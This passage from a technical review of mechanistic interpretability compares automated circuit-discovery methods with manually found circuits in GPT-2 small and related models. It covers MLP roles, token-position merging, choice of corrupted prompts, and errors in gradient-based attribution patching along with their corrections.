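If those eleven MLPs had contributed equal and independent shares, removing one would have lowered the logit difference by about 0.42, or 12%. That is far more than the 1% that was enough to include a head in the manual circuit. If the shares were not independent, some MLPs may compensate for others, as the backup heads do. Ablating all eleven at once may also damage general processing that any task needs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but none of them implies that the later MLPs are irrelevant.

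A search that removes edges cumulatively will encounter the same dependence. It may remove the first few MLPs with little effect, but the remaining ones then become harder to remove. An MLP in the resulting circuit does not contradict the manual study, which never showed that the model can do without it.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) extends the single-layer result to GPT-2 small fine-tuned on IOI prompts and on deliberately corrupted versions of them. In both cases, only the first MLP contributed significantly to the task. These measurements concern layers individually, so they don't explain the effect of the joint knockout.

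*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a greatly simplified version of the task in models without MLPs. Attention alone can evidently carry out the basic logic of excluding the repeated name. GPT-2 may still use its MLPs for this, since it has to handle real names in real sentences.

The manual study's limited scope can easily be mistaken for a stronger claim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's GPT-5 describing the IOI circuit from memory and assigning MLPs "a relatively minor role" compared to the heads. The joint knockout does not support that description.

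### How comparisons score an added MLP

Researchers who grade an automated search against the manual IOI circuit have to decide how to treat MLPs. Conmy and colleagues included all of them in their reference graph, with connections to every listed head. An edge from MLP 3 to Name Mover head 9.9 therefore counts as correct even though nobody had tested it, and an edge from MLP 3 to head 9.2 counts as a false positive because that head isn't listed.

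When Hanna and colleagues measured how well EAP-IG recovers manual circuits, they left MLPs out of the IOI comparison because the manual circuit excludes them. They warned that the "ambiguous role of MLPs" probably made the assessment somewhat flawed.

To see how much this choice matters, suppose a search returns 20 components: 12 heads from the manual circuit, two other heads and six MLPs. Precision is the share of returned components that are in the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit that the search returned.

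| Treatment of MLPs | Correct | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference has heads only, so MLPs count as wrong | 12 | 8 | 60% | 46% (12 of 26) |
| Reference includes all 12 MLPs | 18 | 2 | 90% | 47% (18 of 38) |
| Comparison ignores MLPs | 12 | 2 | 86% | 46% (12 of 26) |

The same six MLPs are false positives in the first row and correct in the second. A search that returned all 12 MLPs and no heads would have 0% precision under the first rule and 100% under the second.

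Ignoring MLPs causes a problem when researchers compare edges, even though it seems the most neutral choice. Where path patching shows a direct link between two heads, an automated search may instead find one edge from the first head into an MLP and another from that MLP to the second head. A comparison that ignores MLPs drops both edges, so the search gets no credit for finding the connection.

Whether the manual circuit includes MLPs may also affect which automated method looks better. On IOI, where the manual circuit omits them, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG recovered the manual edges about equally well. On the greater-than task, where the manual circuit includes MLPs, EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP for both components and edges. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the MLPs are only one possible reason for the different results.

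### What the first MLP does

At each position, MLP 0 receives the token's embedding, information about its position, and whatever the heads in layer 0 have added. The model has barely processed the context at this point, so MLP 0's output should depend largely on the token itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* describes MLP 0 as an "extended embedding". On this view, MLP 0 turns the initial representation of "Mary" into one that later components can use more easily.

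Wang and colleagues relied on something similar when they tested whether the Name Movers copy names. They fed the heads the residual stream after the first MLP (MLP 0) instead of the raw embedding. The heads copied the names successfully, which shows that the residual stream contains a usable form of the name by that point. Because the test did not compare the two inputs, it does not show how much of this is due to MLP 0.

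The loss of an extended embedding only partly explains the effect of knocking out MLP 0. Replacing its output with an average over prompts with other names removes much of the information that distinguishes the names, which alone should bring the logit difference close to zero. Instead, the difference changed sign, and the model favoured the name that appears twice.

A circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on this MLP, as another task shows. Hanna and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, while the other methods did much better. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to MLP 0, which EAP underrated.

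At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the likely reason is the missing edge to MLP 0, in which case omitting one edge can affect faithfulness more than including many correct ones.

One reason to include MLP 0 in the IOI circuit is that a circuit meant to run on its own needs a route from input to output, and that route appears to fail without MLP 0. An objection is that the model seems to need MLP 0 on nearly every task, but the manual circuit includes induction heads, which are also general-purpose.

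The better argument for treating MLP 0 separately is that it reveals little about how IOI differs from other tasks. Shared components can make unrelated circuits look alike. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks and found that any two shared at least a quarter of their combined components, yet most circuits achieved almost nothing when run on another circuit's task. They suggested weighting each edge by its importance when measuring overlap, and gave the edge into MLP 0 as an example of one that is often crucial.

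It therefore makes sense to keep MLP 0 in an automated IOI circuit but describe it as shared input processing, much like the embedding. The manual analysis left MLP 0 running and read names from its output, so the disagreement is mostly about which components to list. This reasoning does not extend to the later MLPs. If the model uses them to process information about the repeated name, the manual account is incomplete.

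### Late MLPs in the greater-than task

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a manual circuit in which MLPs play a central role. It studies prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Variengien had also worked on the IOI circuit. Both studies used path patching, but the greater-than study tested MLPs as well as heads.

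Their metric was the total probability of two-digit years after the start year minus the total probability of the rest. The intact model scored 81.7%. The researchers patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the output, using activations from prompts in which the start year ended in 01. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects.

An MLP cannot read from earlier positions, so another component had to bring the start year to these four. Further patching identified a group of heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the start year and raise the score of that number at the end of the prompt. The MLPs then turn this signal into higher scores for later years. The next table shows how far performance fell when the researchers patched each MLP's direct path to the output or its paths through later MLPs.

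| MLP | Direct path | Through later MLPs | Years its output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Tracks the start year but does not favour later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Years after the start year |
| 11 | Its only path | None | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

The circuit scored 72.7% when the rest of the model ran on 01 prompts. Corrupting only the circuit instead lowered the score to −36.6%.

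They also patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computed greater-than alone. A neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of scores up or down, but the right pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons, added together, produced a rough version of the comparison.

ACDC's results on this task agree well with the manual account. In one run by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC recovered 68 edges, all of them in the manual circuit, and found all five types of component. The edges include a path from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. An automated search can thus select MLPs without adding anything to the manual circuit, if the manual researchers have examined those MLPs.

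The agreement is only partial, since the run recovered 26% of the reference circuit's 262 edges. The manual circuit connects all earlier layers to the queries of the middle-layer heads, and these connections would have made up more than half of the reference graph. As a compromise, Conmy and colleagues kept only the connections from early MLPs, so an edge from any of these MLPs to those queries counts as correct.

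The successful run used probability difference as its metric. With that metric, ACDC's area under the curve across all thresholds was 0.461, slightly below chance, compared with 0.853 for KL divergence. The 68-edge circuit shows that close agreement is possible, but it is not typical of ACDC's performance with this metric.

Two accounts can also agree on which MLPs matter but differ on what those MLPs do. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the task with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features. The paper found influential late-layer features that promote larger numbers, but some of them barely responded to the start year. For example, one promoted 62 even when the start year was 90.

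The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was in layer 8, although in the manual account MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs. The two findings may be compatible. A transcoder feature can write to the output of every later MLP, and Goodfire summed these contributions. A route that path patching would count as indirect can therefore appear as the direct effect of a layer 8 feature. Goodfire also selected its features from a single prompt with the start year 1711, which may explain why some of them worked only for a narrow range of years.

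### MLP 7 in gendered pronouns

A search can also pick out an MLP before anyone has found a circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues describe a project in which Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". The corrupted prompts began with "That person" instead of a name. The graph had separate components for the important token positions, so the search could show which MLP mattered and at which position.

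In the resulting circuit, MLPs were more important than they are in IOI. MLPs 3 and 5 mattered at the name, and MLPs 10 and 11 had the largest direct effects on the output. The most surprising result was MLP 7 at the word "is", which had more incoming edges than any other component. The circuit suggests that information about the name takes the following route:

1. Head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name at its own position, and other MLPs there process it further.
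2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 carry the result from the name to "is".
3. MLP 7 processes it at "is".
4. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 read from "is" and raise the score of the right pronoun.

The model might not store information about gender at "is", since the later heads could attend to the name directly. Mathwin and colleagues therefore checked the attention patterns in the intact model. They found that heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name, and 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is". Path patching on intermediate components also supported the route through "is".

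These checks make the pathway more credible than an MLP that only appears in an IOI circuit. Most ACDC runs on IOI merge the token positions, so they don't show at which position an added MLP acts or which heads supply it. For MLP 7, the search produced a specific prediction about several heads, which the researchers could test without ablating anything.

The evidence is stronger for the route through "is" than for any particular function of MLP 7. Attention patterns show where heads read from but not what an MLP does to the information in between. The corrupted prompts removed the name along with its gender, so some of the selected components may only detect that the sentence is about a named person. Corrupted prompts with a name of the opposite gender would help separate these components from those that respond to gender.

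## High-scoring edges with no role in the manual account

Automated searches select edges, so they can disagree with a manual circuit even when both contain the same components. On IOI, a search may give a high score to an edge between two heads that Wang and colleagues listed but never connected. Some of these scores are wrong because the methods rely on approximations. But an accurately scored edge can also be missing from the manual account. The researchers may have left it active during their tests without examining it, or it may combine several functions. It may also matter only in comparison with certain prompts, or only on some of the prompts in the dataset.

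### Edges that the manual test left active

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of heads with links between the groups, but they measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. In that test, every head in the circuit sent its actual output to all later components, whether or not the circuit linked them. For example, the circuit has no link from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers, yet the Name Movers received the Previous Token Heads' output.

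Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with edges. They kept the IOI prompt's activations on the listed edges and replaced those on all other edges with averages over three-name prompts. In the original test by Wang and colleagues, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in favor of the correct name. With edges ablated, it recovered close to 150%. The unlisted edges that the original test left active must therefore lower the logit difference on balance, so a search that ranks edges by absolute score should select some of them.

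Part of the gap between 87% and 150% may come from how the scores are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But it recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, and those percentages average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores on IOI than averaging the percentages. Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap, because edge ablation still scored well above head ablation when Miller and colleagues compared the two side by side.

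The scores also vary widely between prompts. With heads ablated, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average partly because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

In another task, unlisted edges had the opposite effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that ACDC selected under all of their conditions for the copying task in Pythia models. They compared keeping only those edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The extra edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A test that ablates whole components can therefore hide the effects of unlisted edges, whether they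 help or hurt.

These comparisons do not show which edges are responsible. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced some of these edges on prompts that repeat both names. One prompt takes the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store and adds a remark that Mary was happy before John gives the drink. Discarding every repeated name would leave no answer, but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary". They called this format DoubleIO. A TripleIO prompt mentions Mary three times.

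| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Manual circuit | Circuit with restored edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 (10 edges added) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 (20 edges added) |

The manual circuit does better than the model on the two new formats because of the ablation. The test cuts all paths outside the circuit, including those that would carry the information that "Mary" is also repeated to the Duplicate Token Heads. In the intact model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". The ablation thus biases the circuit toward rejecting "John", an effect Nainani and colleagues call S2 Hacking.

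Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads lowers the circuit's logit difference and brings it closer to the model's. These edges have a real function, but the manual account has no role for them because ordinary IOI prompts contain only one "Mary".

Researchers also have no agreed list of edges to compare a search with. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the IOI circuit with 1,041 edges, including those to and from MLPs, while Nainani and colleagues count 110 edges among the same 26 heads and the input tokens. Whether an edge is missing from the manual circuit can depend on which reconstruction a researcher uses.

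### One edge at several token positions

Most automated searches give an edge one score for the whole prompt, even if the components at its ends do different things at different tokens, as happens in the docstring circuit. In the prompt described earlier, the model should continue with "shape", the argument that follows "size" in the function definition.

Head 1.4 contributes to this answer in two places. In the function definition, at the comma after "size", it attends to "size" and copies information about it. Head 2.0 carries this information to "shape". At the last "param" in the docstring, head 1.4 works as an induction head, attending to "size" because that word followed the previous "param". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use both pieces of information to find the argument that comes after "size" in the definition.

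ACDC's docstring graph merges the token positions, so it has a single node for head 1.4. An edge into that node may support the copying in the definition, the induction in the docstring, or both. A researcher who knows only one of these roles will see no purpose in edges that serve the other.

In a follow-up study, researchers classified about five million rows of the head's attention pattern from 5,000 training prompts and found a third behaviour: the head often attends from the start of an indented line of code to an earlier line with a similar token or deeper indentation. They then built prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the first token of the prompt. The share of prompts where the top prediction was right fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation and from 100% to 80% for copying from recent tokens. Doing this at other positions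 made little difference to the probability of the right answer.

Merging positions also distorts the ranking of edges, even if the score at every position is accurate. The next table shows three made-up edges in a prompt with four tokens.

| Edge | Scores at the four positions | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, −4.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

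Ranking the three edges by summed score puts B first and A last, while ranking them by largest single effect reverses the order. A search that sums the scores would keep B, even though a manual analysis may find no clear role for it at any token, and might drop A, which has the strongest single effect.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how EAP's edge ranking on IOI in GPT-2 small depends on the way scores are combined across positions. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between a ranking in which opposite signs at different positions could cancel and one in which they could not. Similarly, 17.5% differed between summing absolute scores over positions and taking the largest. Less than 4% differed when the same rule was used on different samples of prompts, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the change.

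Haklay and colleagues' method scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges for the queries, keys and values through which an attention head moves information from one token to another. To compare prompts of different lengths, they group tokens into labelled spans, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

One test measured how often a circuit's top prediction matched the model's. On IOI and greater-than, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than the merged ones. The size of this improvement depends partly on how edges are counted, because a merged circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. Agreement also depended on the choice of spans. On greater-than, the human-designed spans separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, while one set of spans written by a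 language model put all four digits together. Small circuits built with the four-digit span agreed with the model less often.

When a search that merges token positions returns an unexplained edge, splitting the edge by position may show that it performs a familiar function at one token and an unexamined one at another. Merging can also hide a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored two heads from the manual circuit at an extra position, and a merged search would not show that difference.

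### What each contrast prompt can reveal

As described earlier, a search cannot detect an edge that carries the same activation on the original and the corrupted prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted prompts of Wang and colleagues and of Hanna and colleagues might be, in that order:

- All names replaced: "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to"
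- Only the repeated name replaced: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to"

The two prompts can reveal different edges, as the following table shows. An edge marked "Yes" carries different activations on the two prompts, so patching it can have an effect, but doesn't always.

| Edge | All names replaced | Only the repeated name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First "John" → Previous Token Heads | Yes | No |
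| Previous Token Heads → keys of the Induction Heads | Yes | No |
| Second "John" → queries of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads | Yes | Yes |
| Induction Heads → S-Inhibition Heads | Yes | Yes |
| S-Inhibition Heads → queries of the Name Movers | Yes | Yes |
| "Mary" → values of the Name Movers | Yes | No |
| Name Movers → output | Yes | Yes |
| Edges that carry only sentence structure | No | No |

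Replacing every name lets the search detect the route from "Mary" to the Name Movers, which may run through MLP 0 and other components that supply the name in a usable form. Edges on this route can score highly even though they play no part in detecting the repeated name, the part of the task that the manual account explains in most detail. If only the second "John" is replaced, the route from "Mary" carries the same information in both runs, so the search doesn't detect it. An edge from MLP 0 to a Name Mover may still get some score if the search merges positions, because MLP 0's output changes at the replaced name.

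The researchers who found the docstring circuit used this dependence deliberately. They corrupted one part of the prompt at a time:

1. Replacing "shape" in the definition revealed heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the answer.
2. Replacing the two arguments before it in the definition revealed head 2.0, and head 1.4 at the comma.
3. Replacing the same two arguments in the docstring revealed head 1.4 at the last "param".

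A search that replaces all the argument names at once would combine these results. The researchers also expected none of the three corruptions to reveal heads 0.2 and 0.4, and said that finding such heads would require prompts outside the docstring format.

The replacement value matters as much as the prompt. Miller and colleagues showed this on Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights researchers compile from a known program instead of training them. One such model computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its last attention head requires each token's position, which it gets through the edge from the input.

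A search can correctly measure an edge that carries position information as either necessary or unnecessary, depending on how it replaces the edge's activation. Replacing the activation with its value on another prompt preserves the information, because position 3 is the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the information and the model fails, so the edge is necessary.

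Conmy and colleagues defined the reference circuits for two Tracr models as the edges needed under zero ablation, but in their main comparison they replaced activations with those from other prompts. ACDC scored poorly in that comparison, although it recovered the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuits as the edges needed when activations come from other prompts, and adapted the two rival methods to test edges instead of components. All three methods then recovered the reference circuits perfectly, so much of the apparent failure came from scoring circuits found with one kind of ablation against a reference defined by another.

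Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task", and that a set of prompts has no best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. On IOI, replacing activations with averages over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also contain the components that produce it. An edge that appears only under zero ablation may help produce this information, which Wang and colleagues' method supplied through the averages. Averages over ordinary web text would have much the same effect as zeros, because they would also lack the context of an IOI sentence.

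Once a researcher has stated the question, one circuit can be more correct than another, because some methods don't suit that question. A circuit defined by its edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one defined at particular tokens should be tested at those tokens.

Another choice is whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from one other prompt. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything with averages, the model was right a third of the time, as expected by chance. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations favoured the other sport. An edge can therefore get a high score because it blocks a particular wrong answer that the other prompt introduced.

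### Prompts that use different routes

Most searches average their scores over many prompts. An edge that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and nothing on the rest scores 1. A circuit built from these averages may contain edges from two different routes, though no single prompt uses them all.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt instead of averaging across prompts. It uses 100 prompts for each combination of 15 sentence templates and two name orders. The order is ABBA when the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John") and BABA when the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John").

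Their method needs no corrupted prompt. It starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and traces why each one attends where it does. It splits the outputs of earlier components into the directions that the head's query and key weights respond to, which they call signals. It then searches for a small set of signals without which the attention weight would fall below a threshold, and repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

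No single IOI circuit appeared in any of the three models studied. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by template wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped less strongly by name order, and many clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

Name Mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 families and copies the correct name in each, but the signals that direct its attention are nearly opposite. On a typical BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark the indirect object with a signal that an automated labelling program described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and 9.9 attends to the name where the two signals match. On ABBA prompts, the indirect object is the first of the pair, so this signal cannot identify it. Heads in the first two layers, including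 0.9 and 0.11, instead mark it with more general signals about sentence structure.

Neither head 0.9 nor head 0.11 is in the manual circuit. An edge from one of them to 9.9 could score highly in a pooled search, and the manual account would not explain it. Looking at ABBA prompts alone would make the explanation easier to find. The signal labels need some caution because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test for having a reliable description. The finding that the signals into 9.9 are opposed does not depend on the labels.

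Nainani and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They repeated the original path-patching analysis on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts and recovered all 26 heads of the manual circuit. The circuits had 120 and 130 edges, compared with 110 for ordinary IOI, and contained every edge of the original.

The two results are compatible because they describe the circuit at different levels of detail. Franco and colleagues found that the families were clearest when they compared the signals on each edge, and weaker when they compared only components or edges. The same heads can therefore belong to both families but respond to different information. Name order mattered in Nainani and colleagues' data too. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did. Previous Token head 2.2 attended more strongly to whichever name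 came first.

The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted are a reason not to assume that different edges implement different mechanisms. Of the edges that ACDC selected for only one range of token frequencies, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of three repeated runs. When the researchers added these edges to the ones common to all conditions, the accuracy gain on the other frequency ranges was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the range where ACDC had found them.

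The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different frequency ranges. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the answer of the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time. As a control, they trained small transformers on a task in which a cue selects one of two rules, and confirmed that the rules used different components. Their tests detected this separation, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms at least in a simple case.

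Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one template works on prompts from another. Without that test, some differences between the IOI families may be interchangeable alternatives. But the copying study merged token positions and did not examine signals within components, so it could have missed the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues report. It also changed only how common the tokens were, whereas swapping the names changes sentence structure. The best evidence for two routes in GPT-2 small is the change in what head 9.9 responds to, which a list of edges would not show.

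### The position signal and the word "and"

Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads rely heavily on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. They did not know how the model represents this position and left the question for future work. Researchers later studied it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Their results suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and", rather than its position in the sentence.

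The researchers began with the output of the attention heads in layer 5, which contains three of the four Induction Heads. They removed one feature at a time on 100 prompts, and removing a feature lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 in only three cases. Two of these features mattered mainly on BABA prompts and respond to a repeated name that earlier came before "and". The third mattered on ABBA prompts and responds to a repeated name that earlier came after "and". All three come mostly from Induction head 5.5. The head's attention pattern would look like ordinary induction in both cases, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by studying attention patterns.

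They then tested the idea without the autoencoders, by patching the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In the table, 100% is the intact model's logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when that output is replaced with zeros.

| Corrupted prompt | Relation of the repeated name to "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the subject | Unchanged | About 93% |
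| "and" replaced with "alongside" | Removed | About 43% |

Replacing "and" with "alongside" reduced the logit difference far more than changing the names and moving them to different positions. This is strong evidence that "and" matters, but it does not show that "and" is the only contributor, since a substantial part of the logit difference remained without it. The word "alongside" may also have disrupted other processing of the sentence.

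This finding helps explain how an edge can matter on IOI and still have no role in the manual account. The three-name prompts keep the word "and", so patching with them cannot isolate an edge that carries only information about that word. On BABA prompts, "and" comes right after the first "John", where the Induction Heads attend. On ABBA prompts, it comes before "John", so some earlier component would have to pass the information on. A search that replaces "and" could give the edge from that component a high score, even though the published circuit has no step for it.

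The manual account of the S-Inhibition Heads also needs revising. The researchers examined how head 8.6 uses the layer 5 features to direct Name Mover 9.9. On ABBA prompts, the features reduce 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which is the subject, as the manual account predicts. On BABA prompts, they increase its attention to the name after "and", which is the indirect object. The head therefore works partly by promoting the right name, not only by suppressing the wrong one. This agrees with Franco and colleagues' later finding that GPT-2 marks the indirect object on BABA prompts as the second item in a pair.

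Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the attention scores on this path. The autoencoders reproduced the outputs of layers 0, 7 and 8 less well, so the researchers could not trace the features through the whole circuit.

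## Components gained or lost through errors in the scores

A search can also select or drop a component because its score is wrong. Fast methods estimate effects from gradients, and these estimates can be far off. Scores also vary with the prompts, the settings and the order of the tests. The resulting disagreements disappear when researchers measure the effect exactly or repeat the search.

### How a gradient misjudges an intervention

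EAP's estimate is right only if the slope of the metric at the clean prompt stays the same up to the corrupted value. The slope often changes in attention because the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, is almost flat once one token has nearly all the weight.

Suppose a head divides its attention between Mary and John. Its weight on Mary is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is Mary's attention score minus John's, and the head adds 4 times this weight to the logit difference. On the clean prompt, $x$ is 6, so the weight is 0.9975. The corrupted query lowers $x$ to −2 and the weight to 0.119. Patching the query lowers the logit difference by 4 × 0.878 = 3.51. But the slope of the weight at $x = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is 4 × 8 × 0.0025 = 0.08. A search that relies on this estimate would probably leave out the query.

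The gradient can also overestimate a head's effect. If the head starts with its attention evenly split, the slope is 0.25, and the same shift of −8 gives a predicted fall of 8. The head adds only 2 to the logit difference at that point, so the actual fall cannot exceed 2. An overestimate like this could add a component to the circuit that matters much less than its high score would indicate.

Another error arises when a component's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through later components have opposite signs. Suppose that patching a head in layer 5 changes the logit difference by −2.0 directly and by +1.8 through layer 8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving +1.98, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of the true value.

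On IOI, the Name Movers raise Mary's score directly but also trigger the heads that suppress it. EAP's score for the edge from a Name Mover to the output covers only the direct effect. Its score for an edge from an S-Inhibition Head into a Name Mover combines both effects, which could cancel out, so EAP could miss that edge.

### The two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) described both problems in attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate to components instead of edges, and proposed a fix for each. They called the corrected version AtP\*.

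To score a query or key, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with its corrupted value and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example above, the recomputed weight falls by 0.878, and multiplying that drop by 4 gives the correct 3.51. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero. It then combines the estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$:

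$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell|$$

In a 12-layer version of the cancellation example, dropping layer 8 removes the indirect effect and leaves an estimate of 2.0 in absolute value. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02. The estimates sum to 2.2, so the score is 2.2/11 = 0.2. It equals the true size only by coincidence, but it is no longer close to zero.

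Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test they scored each head's queries, keys, values and outputs separately at every token, and in another they scored MLP neurons. In the largest model, on a prompt to name Barcelona's country, ranking by the plain gradient put many important queries and keys far too low. Recomputing the attention weights corrected most of these errors.

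GradDrop recovered three important neurons that the plain gradient had scored far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which indicates strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt.

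The tests show that gradients can miss components with large measured effects. They did not include a comparison with manual circuits, so they do not show how often such misses explain a disagreement with a manual circuit.

### A second-order correction and head 4.11

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the gradient by also estimating how the slope changes:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

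Here $\Delta$ is the effect of patching, $M$ is the metric as a function of the component's activation, $\delta$ is the change in that activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The extra term takes one more backward pass. Its size relative to the gradient estimate also serves as a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near 0 means the slope barely changes. At a score near 1, the correction is as large as the original estimate and could reverse its sign. Researchers can flag components above a threshold, such as 0.3, and correct only those. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and measure the slope and curvature again at each step.

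Applied to the saturated head above, the methods give these results:

| Method | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3.51 |
| Gradient | −0.08 |
| Gradient with recomputed attention | −3.51 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.39 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −3.68 |

The head's reliability score is about 4, so the method flags it easily. But a single correction recovers only about a ninth of the effect, because the curvature at the starting point is also small.

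The next table gives median errors for attention heads in four models, with and without a one-step correction of every head. The last two columns show the results when Zhang and Wang corrected only components with scores above 0.3.

| Model | Error, gradient | Error, all heads corrected | Components flagged | Fall in median error from correcting those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% | – | – |
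| Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% | 19.0% | 30.1% |

The flagged share is uncertain. In another test on Pythia-410M, with 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons, the same threshold flagged 40% of components, and Zhang and Wang do not reconcile the two figures. In that test, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

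The most important heads also have larger errors than the median. For the five heads with the largest true effects on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error was 18.1% of the range of true effects. One correction step reduced it to 12.0%, and five steps reduced it to 3.0%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps reduced it only to 18.0%. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the error was still 40.7% after five steps.

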